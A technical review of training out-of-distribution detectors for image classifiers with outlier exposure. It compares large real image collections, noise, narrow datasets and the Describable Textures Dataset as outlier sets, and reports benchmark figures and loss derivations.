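# Synthetic and texture datasets as substitutes for real outliers in training out-of-distribution detectors

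## Training a detector on outliers, and why a cheap substitute is wanted

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. Inputs that do belong to one of those classes are called in-distribution (ID) data. For example, a network that sorts small photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign one of those ten classes even to a house number, a patch of tree bark or a medical scan. An OOD detector is meant to flag such images before anyone relies on the network's answer.

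One way to build a detector is to show the network example outliers during training. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) gave this approach its common name, outlier exposure (OE), and took its image outliers from collections of millions of photographs. Such collections are expensive to assemble and clean, and the owners of one withdrew it in 2020. Researchers are therefore interested in cheaper outlier sets, such as a few thousand texture photographs, a handful of images, noise, pictures from a generative model, or altered copies of the training data.

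### From a classifier to a detector

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives one positive output per class, with the outputs summing to one. No output represents inputs that belong to none of the classes. The outputs depend only on the differences between logits, and a modest difference is enough for a confident answer. For example, with ten classes, if one logit is 4.5 above nine equal ones, its class gets an output of about 0.91.

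Ordinary training widens those gaps. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the output on the correct class, so it reaches zero only when that output reaches 1. It has no term for images outside the classes, so training doesn't directly control the network's behaviour on them. An unfamiliar image may still contain features that the network uses for its own classes, such as a round shape or a furry patch, and these can produce a wide gap. *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Seifi, Chumerin and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to the training target, because a model that must always choose a class with confidence close to 1 will probably do the same for OOD inputs.

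Still, Hendrycks and Gimpel showed in 2017 that a trained classifier's largest softmax output tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, and a detector based on this difference became the standard baseline. Its outlier score is minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP). An image with a top output of 0.91 scores −0.91, and an image with ten equal outputs scores −0.10, the highest score possible with ten classes. The user sets a threshold, say −0.5, and the detector flags every image that scores above it. This requires no extra training and no outliers, so OE is worth the extra work only if it detects outliers better.

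### The outlier exposure objective

OE adds one term to the classifier's loss. Write p(x) for the softmax outputs on an image x, y for the correct class of an ID image and U for the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/k. Training then minimises

(average over ID images of −log p_y(x)) + λ × (average over outliers of H(U; p(x′))),

where H(U; p) = −(1/k) × (log p_1 + … + log p_k) is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the output. The first average is ordinary classification. The second is smallest when the network spreads its output evenly over all classes on an outlier, and λ sets how much that counts. Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images, a value they chose so that classification accuracy hardly suffered.

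If a network with ten classes assigns an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine, the outlier term is −(ln 0.91 + 9 ln 0.01)/10, or about 4.15. The term's minimum is −ln 0.10, about 2.30, which it reaches when the network assigns 0.10 to every class. The 0.91 contributes less than 0.01 to the 4.15, so the term penalises the network almost entirely for assigning very low probabilities to the other nine classes.

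The derivative of H(U; p) with respect to a class's logit is that class's output minus 1/k. In the example, it is 0.91 − 0.10 = 0.81 for the favoured class, so a training step lowers that logit, and 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09 for each of the others, so the same step raises them. Every derivative is zero when all ten outputs are equal.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned an already trained classifier with this objective, for ten epochs (passes over the ID training data) in most image experiments. They found that training from scratch with outliers tends to give better detectors and lower classification error, but takes more time and sometimes more memory. The outlier term can take different forms. For a model that estimates probability densities and has no classes, they used a margin loss, which pushes the model to assign outliers lower likelihood than ID images.

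A later variant, energy-based fine-tuning, uses the energy of an input, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated logits. As Seifi and colleagues describe it, the procedure computes the mean energy of the ID data and the mean energy of the outliers, then fine-tunes the network to push the energy of ID images below the ID mean and the energy of outliers above the outlier mean.

### Two metrics, and two meanings of one of them

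AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input. A detector that assigns scores at random gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but somewhat less representative of practical use, where a detector needs one.

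FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, but papers differ on which group counts as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold flags 95% of OOD images. Seifi and colleagues count ID inputs as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images.

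Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one OOD image for every five ID images and found that OE lowered FPR95 on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 9.5%. With 10,000 ID and 2,000 OOD images, 9.5% means that the detector catches 1,900 outliers and raises 950 false alarms. Under the convention of Seifi and colleagues, the same 9.5% would mean 500 false alarms and 190 missed outliers.

The two versions of FPR95 can differ so much that figures from papers using different conventions are not comparable. Suppose that 94% of OOD images score above every ID image and the remaining 6% score below every ID image. With ID inputs as positives, FPR95 is 6%. With OOD inputs as positives, the threshold has to drop below all the ID images to catch 95% of the outliers, so FPR95 is 100%. AUROC is 94% either way, because swapping the groups and the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

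Some papers also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are true positives, and recall is the share of positives that the detector flags. AUPR depends on which inputs count as positive and how common they are, so it too is comparable only between papers with the same set-up.

The choice of score also affects the result. After OE training, Hendrycks and colleagues detected outliers better by scoring each image with −H(U; p), which the training had shaped, than with the MSP. When a Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels) classifier was tested on Gaussian noise, changing only the score raised AUROC from 76.5% to 97.1%. A gap of a few points between two outlier sets therefore means little if they were evaluated with different scores.

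### Near and far outliers

Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that puts 35 detection methods through common tests. It separates near-OOD data, which differ from the ID data only in what they depict, from far-OOD data, which also differ obviously in style. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 (a companion dataset with 100 other classes) and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets include handwritten digits, textures and photographs of scenes.

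A detector can do well on far-OOD data by picking up superficial differences between datasets, and some researchers have criticized the early benchmarks for this. If most of the test sets are digits, textures and noise, a detector's average score can be high even though it is poor at telling a pickup truck from a truck.

### The image collections

The original OE experiments used 80 Million Tiny Images as the main outlier set for detectors trained on the CIFAR datasets and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman published this large collection of 32 × 32 colour images from the web in 2008. CIFAR-10 is a relabelled subset of it, so the outliers match the ID images in size and origin. Because of this overlap, Hendrycks and colleagues had to remove every CIFAR image from the outlier set before using it.

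In 2020 a study by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic labels in 80 Million Tiny Images. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 of its 79.3 million images were labeled with the same racial slur. The dataset's three creators then withdrew it. In their statement, reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they attributed the offensive labels to an automatic procedure that took its nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. They said the images were too many and too small for people to inspect reliably. They also said the dataset would not return, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

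Many researchers now use 300K Random Images in place of 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich describe it in their code repository, *outlier exposure*, as a cleaned subset of 300,000 images. They removed images that belong to classes in CIFAR or in the scene datasets Places and LSUN, as well as images with divisive metadata. The *Outlier Exposure* example in pytorch-ood, a software library for OOD detection, pairs it with CIFAR-10. Its standing is a little awkward, because the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images asked everyone to delete that collection, and their statement does not mention cleaned subsets.

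For ID images larger than 32 × 32, Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-22K, the full ImageNet collection, which holds 14 million images in about 22,000 categories. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that ImageNet's makers needed more than 50,000 paid workers to check 160 million candidate images. Yang and colleagues found 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people unsafe as labels, either because they were offensive in themselves or because they were likely to offend when misapplied, and planned to remove the 600,040 images in them. From January 2019, while they worked on the problem, they allowed downloads of only the 1,000 categories used in the ImageNet competition.

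The Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) is far smaller, with 5,640 photographs of textures in 47 categories. Many papers use it as a far-OOD test set. Seifi and colleagues used it as their outlier set and argue that it scales better than a huge collection of objects, partly because current generators can also synthesise textures.

### What a large outlier set costs

The number of images needed is the most obvious difficulty and perhaps the least important, since Hendrycks and colleagues note that OE works with only a small fraction of Tiny Images. Cleaning the data is harder to avoid. A broad collection of photographs will contain members of the ID classes, and unless these are removed, the detector is trained to treat the same classes as both ID and outliers.

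Suppose that images of one kind appear equally often in the ID data, with a class label, and among the outliers. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the combined loss is lowest when the network assigns these images a probability of (1 + 0.05)/1.5 = 0.70 for the correct class and about 0.03 for each of the others. If these images were not among the outliers, the best probability for the correct class would be 1. The network therefore learns to be less confident on ordinary ID images, and their scores move towards those of real outliers.

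Yang and colleagues' OpenOOD results are consistent with this. They trained OE on the whole Tiny ImageNet training set without removing the images that belong to CIFAR classes, and it did worse than the plain MSP baseline, which uses no outliers. Near-OOD AUROC was 76.4% against the baseline's 86.9% on CIFAR-10, and 63.7% against 80.1% on CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.4%, against 77.1% for the baseline. UDG, which filters suspected ID images out of the outlier set during training, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 91.9% on CIFAR-10 but stayed below the baseline on CIFAR-100. Each figure comes from a single run, and the benchmark did not tune OE for this outlier set, so contamination may not explain the whole loss.

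Cleaning also has to be redone for every new task. OpenOOD removed 1,207 of the 10,000 images in the Tiny ImageNet test set because they showed CIFAR-10 classes, and 2,502 when the ID dataset was CIFAR-100. Seifi and colleagues' main objection to large outlier sets is that a collection broad enough to represent all possible objects will overlap with many ID datasets and need careful curation each time. Textures largely avoid this problem when the ID classes are objects, though a photograph of a texture can still show the object it belongs to.

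Large outlier datasets also raise legal and ethical problems. ImageNet is available only for research and education, so a company building a commercial detector has to use other data. Offensive content is a problem partly because large datasets are hard to check by hand. A small dataset may have faults too, but a person can find them by looking through it. At five seconds an image, one person could view all of DTD in about eight hours, but would need over 400 hours for the 300,000 random images and more than twelve years without a break for the original Tiny Images.

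### What a substitute has to show

A synthetic or texture dataset is an adequate substitute for a large set of real outliers if a detector trained on it performs as well on held-out OOD test sets, and if this remains true when the ID dataset changes.

A "held-out" test set here is one used only for testing and drawn from a source that supplied no outliers for training. Keeping individual images apart is not enough, because images from one source share features besides their subject, such as resolution, cropping, compression and typical colours. A network can satisfy the outlier term by learning those features. It will then flag new images from the same source almost perfectly, but may have learned nothing about unfamiliar images in general. For example, when Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of images as outliers, the classifier soon memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds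 of outlier no better than before.

Some published results test a detector on the same dataset that supplied its training outliers, which affects how to interpret them. Seifi and colleagues train on DTD and also include it among their ten test sets for CIFAR-10. Their DTD result measures how well the detector recognises textures after training on textures, so only the other nine test sets can provide evidence of transfer. In OpenOOD, Tiny ImageNet is both the source of OE's outliers and a near-OOD test set, which makes OE's poor near-OOD result more surprising.

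The rule excludes some fair tests. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Tiny ImageNet classifier with outliers from ImageNet-22K and tested it on other ImageNet classes, after removing the test classes from the outlier set. All three groups of images came from ImageNet, so the detector could not use differences between sources to separate ID images from outliers. This is a reasonable test for unfamiliar classes, but it cannot show that the detector works on images from other sources.

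Tuning can also break the rule. Some earlier methods adjusted their settings separately for each OOD test set, which requires knowing the outliers in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues instead made artificial outliers for choosing λ and did not use the test sets. These outliers included averages of two ID images and images cut into sixteen patches and shuffled.

A detector training method that works with one ID dataset may not work with another. Textures contrast clearly with photographs of cars and dogs, but they may contrast poorly with tissue samples or satellite images, which are themselves largely texture. Large collections of real images have had similar limits. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* (2021) reports that OE's creators could not get it to work on the 1,000-class ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, although it had worked on Tiny ImageNet.

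Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, acknowledge that training on outliers is effective, but object that it needs additional data and that the outliers may not resemble those a deployed system meets. A small, readily available outlier set reduces the first problem but could easily worsen the second, because a few thousand pictures of one kind cover less of what a camera might capture than millions of varied pictures.

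## Large real image collections compared with noise and narrow datasets

The original OE experiments show what a large, varied collection of photographs can achieve, so they are the natural baseline for any substitute. Hendrycks and colleagues tested OE on five ID image datasets: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Places365, which has 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They fine-tuned as described earlier, but used five epochs for Places365 instead of the usual ten.

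The table gives their averages over eight or nine OOD test sets and ten runs. The score is the MSP, and OOD images count as positives.

| ID dataset | Outlier set | FPR95 before OE | FPR95 after OE | AUROC before OE | AUROC after OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
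| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Fine-tuning reduced classification accuracy only slightly, raising the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training the network from scratch with outliers gave a lower error rate, 4.26%, and reduced FPR95 further, to 6.2%. OE also halved FPR95 on CIFAR-10 with a different network design, from 28.4% to 14.0%.

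Training with outliers even helped PixelCNN++, which estimates how probable an image is and has no classes. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the model assigned higher probabilities to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC on SVHN was 15.8%, far below chance. Two epochs of fine-tuning with outliers raised this to 75.8%.

### What the averages contain

Some of the average improvement comes from easy test sets. Three of the eight sets for CIFAR-10 are artificial: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (each value is randomly −1 or 1) and blobs (computer-generated shapes with sharp edges). After OE, FPR95 is below 1% on all three. On the five sets of real images, average FPR95 falls from 40.3% to 14.9%. For CIFAR-100, the average on real images falls from 70.0% to 53.3%, so a detector that catches 95% of the outliers still wrongly flags more than half of the ordinary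 images.

The Tiny ImageNet network shows the opposite pattern. Its FPR95 falls from 65.3% to 3.5% on real images but stays above 45% on the two kinds of noise. Training on millions of photographs did not make this network flag noise reliably, at least when the MSP is the score.

Near-OOD results vary even more. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, OE lowered FPR95 from 43.5% to 28.0%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, it barely changed AUROC, which went from 75.4% to 75.7%. It also failed to help a Places365 classifier detect Places69, a set of scene categories missing from Places365, where FPR95 was 87.3% before and 87.5% after. For a Tiny ImageNet classifier, however, FPR95 on other ImageNet classes fell from 67.3% to 11.6%. Because the standard recipe also fails on the CIFAR-100 and Places365 pairs, failure there does not by itself show that a substitute outlier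 set is worse.

The SVHN results are the best evidence that training on outliers can help a detector recognize images very different from those outliers. The outliers were natural photographs, but the test sets included emojis and photographed letters from street signs. FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on the emojis and from 6.4% to 0.1% on the letters. However, SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is an easy case, because the detector's AUROC was already above 96% on both test sets before it was trained with outliers.

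### Size, variety and closeness

Outlier Exposure (OE) doesn't need a whole image collection. Fine-tuning is so brief that many of the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues used only about 1% of Tiny Images, or roughly 800,000 pictures. Detection was hardly any worse when they used just 50,000.

The variety of outlier images seems to matter more than their number. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only ten kinds of object, and a CIFAR-100 classifier that used them as outliers hardly improved on the baseline. In another experiment, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUPR of 59.2% without outliers, 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty. Further classes added almost nothing, while using Tiny Images as outliers gave 90.5%.

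The authors read this as evidence that variety matters as well as size. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because each class has 500 training images, so adding classes also adds images. The result is still encouraging for small outlier sets. Ten classes contain about 5,000 images, slightly fewer than DTD, and they gave about 60% of the improvement from Tiny Images. This share is somewhat overstated if the average still included CIFAR-100 as a test set.

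The outliers did not have to resemble the OOD test images. The SVHN results show this, as does an early experiment with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in which Tiny Images raised AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%. The authors also found that outlier sets with quite different statistics can work equally well. For a classifier of film reviews, replacing Wikipedia text with books from Project Gutenberg changed average AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%.

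In the text experiments, processing the outlier text to look more like the ID text significantly improved detection. Without this step, according to the paper, the network can use easy cues to tell the two apart, which makes it a weaker detector.

Giving more weight to the outliers that were difficult for the network improved the detector on the hardest anomalies but made it slightly worse at detecting noise. The paper concludes that outliers close to the in-distribution data are not enough on their own to train a detector.

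A single existing dataset is a convenient outlier set because it is already collected and labelled. SVHN, which consists of house-number images, is especially convenient for object classifiers because it contains none of the ID classes. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compares several outlier sets for two CIFAR-100 classifiers, with Tiny ImageNet as the held-out OOD test set. SVHN helped least, CIFAR-10 helped more, and generated images that closely resemble CIFAR-100 helped most. Tiny ImageNet consists of objects, so this test probably favours outliers that also show objects. SVHN might have helped more in a test on signs or documents.

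### Why noisy copies fail

Noise is even easier to obtain. A program can generate any amount of it, and nobody has to check it for offensive labels or for members of the ID classes. However, Hendrycks and colleagues gained nothing from using ID images with added Gaussian noise as outliers. They give no figures, but a network would probably memorise the noise and learn nothing else.

A noisy picture of a dog shows the same dog as the clean picture. The classification term rewards the network for a confident answer on the clean picture, while the outlier term rewards it for equal outputs across all classes on the noisy one. The network can't use the dog's shape to satisfy both terms, so it has to rely on the noise.

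The noise is also very easy to detect, because neighbouring pixels in a clean photograph usually have similar values and the noise makes them differ more. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbours typically differ by 0.05, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Because the noise is independent across pixels, the mean squared difference between neighbours rises from 0.05² = 0.0025 to 0.0025 + 2 × 0.1² = 0.0225. Neighbours then typically differ by 0.15, three times as much as before.

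A filter in the first layer can compute these differences between neighbouring pixels, and later layers can average them over the whole image. A 32 × 32 image has almost 1,000 pairs of horizontal neighbours, so the average is stable enough to separate clean images from noisy ones almost perfectly. The network then only needs to make its logits equal when the average is high.

Once the network has learned this rule, the outlier term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the outliers have almost no further effect on training. A clean photograph of a chair has pixel differences like those of any other photograph, so it doesn't trigger the rule, and the network remains as confident about it as before.

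Using real photographs as outliers makes it harder for the network to rely on simple pixel statistics. Tiny Images pictures match CIFAR images in size and origin, so such statistics are unlikely to separate the two groups, and the network probably has to use what the pictures show.

### Training against smoothed noise

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, got better results from noise. They start from a theorem about networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

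Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region the logit of class k is

α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The gap between the top class k and another class l is therefore α⟨v_k − v_l, x⟩ + (a_k − a_l), which grows without limit as α grows. The softmax output of the top class approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every x, as long as no two classes have the same v in any region.

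In the earlier ten-class example, a gap of 4.5 gave an output of 0.91. If scaling the input doubles this gap to 9, the output rises to 0.999, so the network becomes more confident as the input becomes less like the training data. Hein and colleagues point out that rescaling the softmax outputs afterwards cannot detect such inputs. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have fixed limits, but it gave them a reason to train against inputs far from the data.

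Half of their outliers were images with uniformly random pixel values, and the other half were training images with their pixels shuffled. They then blurred each image to give the noise more large-scale structure, and stretched its contrast back to the full range. The blur also removes many of the abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels that make ordinary noise easy to recognise.

CEDA and ACET both train networks on noise images from the start. In CEDA, the simpler method, half of each batch is noise, and the loss penalises the network's largest softmax output on those images. ACET first searches for a more difficult version of each noise image by changing the pixels in 40 small steps, by at most 0.3 each in total, to make the network as confident as possible. It then trains the network to be unconfident on the result.

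The AUROC results for their CIFAR-10 classifiers were as follows. "Adversarial noise" is noise they altered to raise the network's confidence, using a longer search than in training.

| OOD test set | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
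| LSUN classrooms | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet without CIFAR-like classes | 85.8% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

Noise training improved detection of house numbers (SVHN), which were not in the outlier set, but not of the three sets of photographs. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the OOD images are similar in structure to the ID images. The classifiers lost no accuracy. Test error was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. A CIFAR-100 classifier showed the same pattern. Under ACET, its AUROC rose from 71.0% to 91.2% on SVHN but stayed at about 72% on CIFAR-10.

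Noise was more useful when the ID data were simple. For a classifier of house numbers, ACET raised AUROC from 93.8% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.5% to 99.7% on the classrooms. Photographs look so unlike house numbers that training on smoothed noise may be enough for the classifier to tell them apart. Noise may therefore be a reasonable outlier set for digits but a poor one for photographs of objects.

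Hein and colleagues also tested how training against noise changes a network's confidence away from the training data. They multiplied random noise by a growing factor until each network reached 99.9% confidence. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 with ordinary training and 45.3 with ACET. For MNIST, it rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵, but for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. Every network eventually reached high confidence, as the theorem predicts.

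The benefit is clearer when the scaled noise is clipped to the permitted range of pixel values, so that the images are valid. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. With ACET the share fell to 3.4%, though for SVHN it was still 50.2%. Training against noise is therefore a good way to make a network less confident about noise-like inputs, but on CIFAR it did not make the network better at recognising unfamiliar objects.

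### Noise, digits and photographs side by side

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation*, compared noise, a narrow dataset and varied photographs in one experiment. Their results need some care because they come from an unusual setting, dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a tiny synthetic one. The synthetic set is optimised so that a network trained on it performs as much like a normally trained network as possible. Here the network had only ten distilled images per class. Their standard procedure also distils the outliers, in equal number to the ID images.

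| Outlier source | AUROC | AUPR (ID as positives) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.36% | 67.45% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.81% | 70.59% |
| Uniform noise | 66.71% | 70.13% |
| SVHN | 66.33% | 69.90% |
| 300K Random Images | 70.12% | 73.51% |

The caption of their table doesn't name the ID dataset, but it is probably CIFAR-10, for which they elsewhere report a similar AUROC of 64.06% with ten images per class and no outliers. Their CIFAR averages cover test sets of textures, scenes and objects but not noise or SVHN, so the easily obtained outlier sets improved detection of images from other sources.

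The real photographs in 300K Random Images gave an improvement of 6.8 points, compared with 3.5 for Gaussian noise and 3.0 for SVHN, a narrow dataset of 32 × 32 photographs of house numbers. Ma and colleagues call the two smaller improvements very subtle, though they are about half the size of the largest. Noise did at least as well as SVHN, which suggests that an outlier set needs more than real images to be useful.

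The finding that noise gives half the benefit of photographs may not generalize. With ten images per class, Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier is right only about half of the time, and it may be so overconfident that almost any outliers help. When they trained on all of CIFAR-10, 300K Random Images raised AUROC from 80.0% to 93.2%, a much larger gain, but they did not repeat the noise comparison. Hein and colleagues trained on full CIFAR-10 with smoothed noise and found no improvement on photographs of objects or classrooms.

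In the full-data results, the same 300K Random Images helped much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues used them as outliers for three ten-class subsets of ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, and AUROC rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points, compared with 13.3 for CIFAR-10. The random images are small, so they were presumably enlarged, which would have made them blurry. A network could then separate them from sharp ImageNet photographs by the blur alone, much as it can separate clean images from noisy ones. This explanation is untested, but it would mean that a collection of varied photographs can become a narrow outlier set when the ID images have a different resolution.

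### Where real outliers stand in current benchmarks

OE performed poorly in the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, where the outlier set still contained CIFAR classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with cleaner data. For the two CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet, minus 203 related to CIFAR classes. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they came from the other 800 classes. The figures below are averages over three training runs, and the detection columns show AUROC.

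| ID dataset | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, OE | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, OE | Accuracy, MSP | Accuracy, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

OE lowers accuracy by about half a point on each dataset. Its near-OOD AUROC on both CIFAR datasets is far higher than in the first version of the benchmark. Other details of the benchmark changed too, but the size of the increase suggests that ID images among the outliers caused much of the earlier failure.

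OE is the strongest method in the benchmark for near-OOD detection on both CIFAR datasets, ahead of three other methods that also train on outliers. However, Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data help mainly when the OOD test images resemble the training outliers, and they note that the CIFAR outlier set is similar to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The classes don't overlap, but both sets come from ImageNet, so Tiny ImageNet is not strictly a held-out test set.

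The near-OOD figure is the average AUROC on two test sets. For CIFAR-100 it is 88.3%, so if AUROC on Tiny ImageNet were 100%, AUROC on CIFAR-10 would be 76.6%. That is close to the 75.7% that Hendrycks and colleagues found for the same pair, where OE had hardly helped. All of the near-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 could therefore have come from Tiny ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives at least 89.6% on CIFAR-100, so a real improvement there is more likely.

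OE compares less well with other methods on far-OOD data. LogitNorm, a training method that uses no outliers, reaches 96.7% on CIFAR-10, against 96.0% for OE. On ImageNet-200, OE is about a point worse than the plain MSP baseline and almost five points behind ASH, which reaches 93.9% without outliers or retraining. The benchmark has no OE result for the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues struggled to find outliers that don't overlap with the test data, and knew of no outlier-trained method that had succeeded at that scale.

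*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) also finds that OE does worse than other methods on a large-scale benchmark, and tests whether the distance between the outliers and the OOD test images explains this. Detection got worse as this distance grew, by two different measures. The study also searched for the nearest neighbours of the OOD test images among the ID images and training outliers combined. These neighbours were training outliers on the small-scale benchmark, but not consistently on the large-scale one, which suggests that the outliers there did not cover all of the OOD data.

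This seems to conflict with the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that outliers need not be close to the OOD test images. But their image evidence came from house numbers and handwritten digits. An emoji may look little like a holiday photograph and still be closer to it than to a house number. When the ID data are photographs of many kinds of object, an unfamiliar object can easily be closer to an ID class than to any outlier, so the outlier set has to cover much more.

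## The Describable Textures Dataset as the outlier set

DTD has 47 categories, such as striped, dotted and cracked, with an average of 120 photographs each. Lee and colleagues use DTD only for testing, and note that its images have little semantic content but vary widely in texture. Seifi and colleagues train on it, and their paper is the main evidence on whether textures can replace a large set of real outliers.

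They prefer textures to a huge collection of objects because the objects would overlap with many ID datasets. A photograph of cracked paint doesn't show any particular kind of object, so the same small dataset could serve for many ID datasets with little cleaning.

A dataset without objects can still share features with the ID classes. CIFAR-100 includes leopards and tigers, and a network that recognises them partly by their coats may represent dotted and striped textures similarly. Training it to reject those textures could then interfere with classification. It is also unclear why learning to reject textures would teach a network to reject an unfamiliar animal.

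### Contrastive training and class prototypes

Seifi and colleagues start from supervised contrastive learning (SupCon), which compares images with each other, whereas most of the detectors described so far start from a classifier trained with cross-entropy. An encoder network turns each image into a feature vector, f, and a small second network, the projection head, turns f into another vector, z. All these vectors have length one, so the dot product of two of them is a similarity between −1 and 1.

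For an ID image i, let P be the other images of its class in the same training batch. The SupCon loss is

−(average over p in P of log [exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i·z_j/τ)]),

where j runs over every other image in the batch and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is small when an image is much more similar to members of its own class than to anything else.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch holds one other image of the same class, with a similarity of 0.9, and two images of other classes, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is then about 0.02. If the similarity of 0.5 rises to 0.8, the loss rises to about 0.31. Training therefore concentrates on images of other classes that lie too close.

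SupCon produces features but no classifier. Researchers usually add one by training a final layer with cross-entropy. Seifi and colleagues instead learn a prototype vector θ_k for each class k by minimising the average of −f_i·θ_y, where y is the correct class of image i. This pulls each prototype and the features of its class together. The model assigns a test image to the class whose prototype is most similar to the image's features. The similarities serve as logits, and the outlier score is minus the largest logit. They call this model, which is trained without outliers, PSupCon.

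### Pushing outliers away

Two further terms bring in the outliers. The first works on the projection head and compares each outlier o with the ID images in the batch:

average over outliers of log Σ_j exp(z_o·z_j/τ).

The second works on the encoder's features and compares each outlier with the K class prototypes:

average over outliers of (1/K) × log Σ_k exp(f_o·θ_k/τ).

Both terms fall as the outlier becomes less similar to the ID data, and both depend mainly on the closest match. For example, with τ at 0.1 and ten classes, an outlier might have a similarity of 0.8 to one prototype and zero to the other nine. The first prototype contributes e⁸, or about 2,981, to the sum, and the others contribute one each, so more than 99% of the gradient comes from the first.

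OE's original term, by contrast, is at its minimum whenever the logits are equal, however high they are. An outlier with a similarity of 0.3 to all ten prototypes would have equal logits, but the logarithm in the second term would be 5.3, and it would fall to 2.3 if all ten similarities fell to zero. The new term thus lowers the largest logit itself, which the detector later uses as its score.

The complete objective is

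SupCon loss + γ × (head term) + α × (prototype loss + encoder term),

with γ = 1 and α = 0.1 for real outliers. Neither outlier term compares outliers with one another, so training doesn't require a striped image to resemble a cracked one. Seifi and colleagues expected this to generalise better than forcing the outliers into a group. In their two-dimensional plots of the features, the textures start quite close to the CIFAR-10 images and end in a clearly separate cluster anyway.

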